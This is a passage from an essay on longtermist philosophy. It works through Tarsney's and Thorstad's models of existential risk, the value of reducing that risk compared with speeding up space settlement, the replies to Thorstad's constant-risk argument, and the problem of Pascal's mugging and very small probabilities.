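Tarsney doesn't directly evaluate speeding up progress, but his model has implications for it. Starting settlement 500 years later hardly changes the threshold. If the cancelling events are all catastrophes and happen at the threshold rate, a 500-year delay loses about 6.5 per cent of the value of settlement. One percentage point of safety would then be worth about 74 years of delay. That is still a good reason to put safety first, but a much weaker one than if a percentage point were worth 10 million years.

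The model also changes which part of the future matters. When the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, nearly all the grant's value comes from the next one or two million years. Settlers travelling at a tenth of light speed could fill much of the Milky Way in that time but would hardly have started on other galaxies, so the galaxies slipping out of reach would be almost irrelevant.

Tarsney's results also favour preventing extinction over reforming institutions, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or introduce it themselves. The case for improving the civilisation that expands therefore depends on whether early settlers can make their values permanent.

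### Danger that never goes away

Longtermists often say that humanity is in great danger and that reducing the danger is therefore astronomically valuable. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that great danger can undermine this conclusion, because surviving one threat gains little if equally serious threats keep coming.

His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

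v × (1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but nearly a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent a century.

Now suppose that we reduce this century's risk by a fraction f but can't change later risks. The chance of survival rises by f × r, and surviving is worth v ÷ r, so the gain is:

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The gain doesn't depend on how dangerous the world is. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Even eliminating all of this century's risk can't be worth more than one century.

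A percentage point of safety is worth less when the danger is greater. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth 50 years of human life when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only six months when it is 20 per cent.

Growth in value raises the stakes but doesn't remove the problem. If value grows with the cube of the number of centuries and the risk is 20 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 centuries at today's value. If the risk is 0.2 per cent, the same cut is worth 75 million. Even reducing the risk in every century may not add much. If each century has the same value and the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by 90 per cent in every century adds the value of only 45 centuries.

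Thorstad thinks the "time of perils" hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level, is the best way to defend both the claim that risk is high and the claim that reducing it is enormously valuable. The next table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
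|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 27 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

If the dangerous period lasts 5,000 years, humanity would almost certainly die out before it ended, so how safe humanity would become afterwards hardly matters. But if the danger lasts 200 years and humanity then survives for about a billion years on average, the same cut in risk is worth 16 million years. That is close to the exchange rate given by Bostrom, who also assumed that the danger would eventually fall to almost nothing.

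Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall sharply. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but a united world might not care enough about survival. India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would protect less than seven times as many people as either of theirs does. Thorstad allows for up to a twentyfold increase in concern about extinction, but thinks the risk has to fall by much more than that. Settling nearby planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A plague or hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth might reach Mars too. Thorstad leaves aside whether AI could end the dangerous period, because that raises too many other questions.

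His argument weakens the case for safety more than the case for haste. With a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, a year's delay exposes humanity to an extra risk of about 0.22 per cent before settlement begins. One percentage point of safety is then worth about four and a half years of delay. But haste would also achieve much less, because the settled civilisation probably wouldn't last long. If faster progress also brings the danger closer, hurrying doesn't avoid the extra risk.

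A constant risk discounts the future as pure time preference does, but without treating later people as less important. Thorstad therefore suggests that opponents of longtermism could rely on constant risk instead of pure time preference.

The best reply is that we don't know whether the danger will persist. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 20 per cent a century, but think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will fall after two centuries and leave humanity with a billion years on average. Cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent then adds about 1,600 centuries to humanity's expected future, almost all of it from that 1 per cent chance. The value would be small only if we were almost certain that humanity can never become safe.

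*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes this argument in response to another paper by Thorstad. According to an online *Summary* of that paper, he thinks that leading models neglect important factors and greatly inflate the value of reducing risk. The reply gives a 10 per cent chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10 per cent chance of reaching it after surviving one particular danger. Together these divide the value of reducing that danger by 100, which makes no practical difference when the starting figure is 10⁵² lives.

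A reader objected that this changes the argument, which now requires both a large future threatened by dangerous technology and some way to make all the other dangers disappear. People who don't expect advanced AI to provide such a way may find the case much less attractive. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the case as obvious, but someone can doubt that humanity will ever become safe without being 99.99 per cent sure that it won't.

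The same kind of averaging matters even if the risk never changes. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, compares the economist Nicholas Stern's estimate of a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Humanity's expected survival is about 1,000 years at Stern's rate and about 10,000 at a tenth of that rate. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018 per cent a year. That risk is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's. Uncertainty about a constant risk therefore favours safety, because the longest futures contribute most to the average.

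### Very small chances

These replies work by giving a small probability to a very valuable possibility, which makes many people suspicious. If a stranger promises to save 10⁵⁰ lives by magic in return for five dollars, a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance that he is telling the truth gives an expected gain of ten billion lives, yet most people would refuse to pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

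Tarsney faces the same problem when he allows for uncertainty. He assigns a one-in-a-thousand chance to humanity settling space and, if it does, the same chance to cancelling events happening no more than once in a million years on average. The chance that both assumptions are true is only one in a million, but that is enough to make the grant 47 times as good as public health. He then adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running happy simulated minds. This raises the ratio to more than 100 billion, although the chance that all three assumptions are true is only one in a trillion.

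One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the probability of those star-powered minds, or of settling space at 80 per cent of light speed or more, might be even lower, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought this was overconfident, because both seem to require only feasible technology and understandable motives. He is probably right, but it is uncomfortable that such an important decision could depend on a disagreement about numbers that nobody can test.

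He proposes measuring how much a choice depends on such extremes. The method is to list each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, then remove the same amount of probability from both ends until a different option looks best. On pessimistic assumptions, removing a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸ might eliminate the advantage of safety over public health. If the grant does much more for survival and a large, lasting future is likely, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more.

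Ignoring every small chance would be dangerous, though. If a billion people each ignore an independent one-in-a-billion chance that their actions will end the world, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will end. Small reductions in risk also add up. In the earlier example, ten million researchers together lowered the risk by one percentage point, although each lowered it by only one part in a billion. It would be strange to say that none of their contributions was worthwhile if the project as a whole was.

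Some critics also use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with very high stakes. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the term, complaining that people use it whether or not the probability is low. The essay grants that influencing the far future is less likely to succeed than influencing the near term, but suggests that the probabilities may differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

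Making a small contribution to a realistic project is therefore different from pursuing a wild possibility that would remain unlikely even if everyone worked on it. Preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is a realistic project, and it would also protect people now alive. Speeding up settlement could be realistic too, since faster research might well bring it forward by a few seconds. But both projects have astronomical value only if humanity eventually settles space. Someone who thinks settlement is practically impossible can dismiss the cosmic case for haste entirely and still want to protect life on Earth.

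Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule for ignoring tiny chances. Tarsney has developed one that accounts for our uncertainty about everything else of value in the universe. When that uncertainty is great, a small chance of a vast benefit is harder to ignore. He thinks the rule probably still requires us to put existential risk first when that has the highest expected value, but he considers such cases borderline. A less ambitious approach would leave out the star-powered minds and still count the chance of surviving this century, which is large enough to matter without them.
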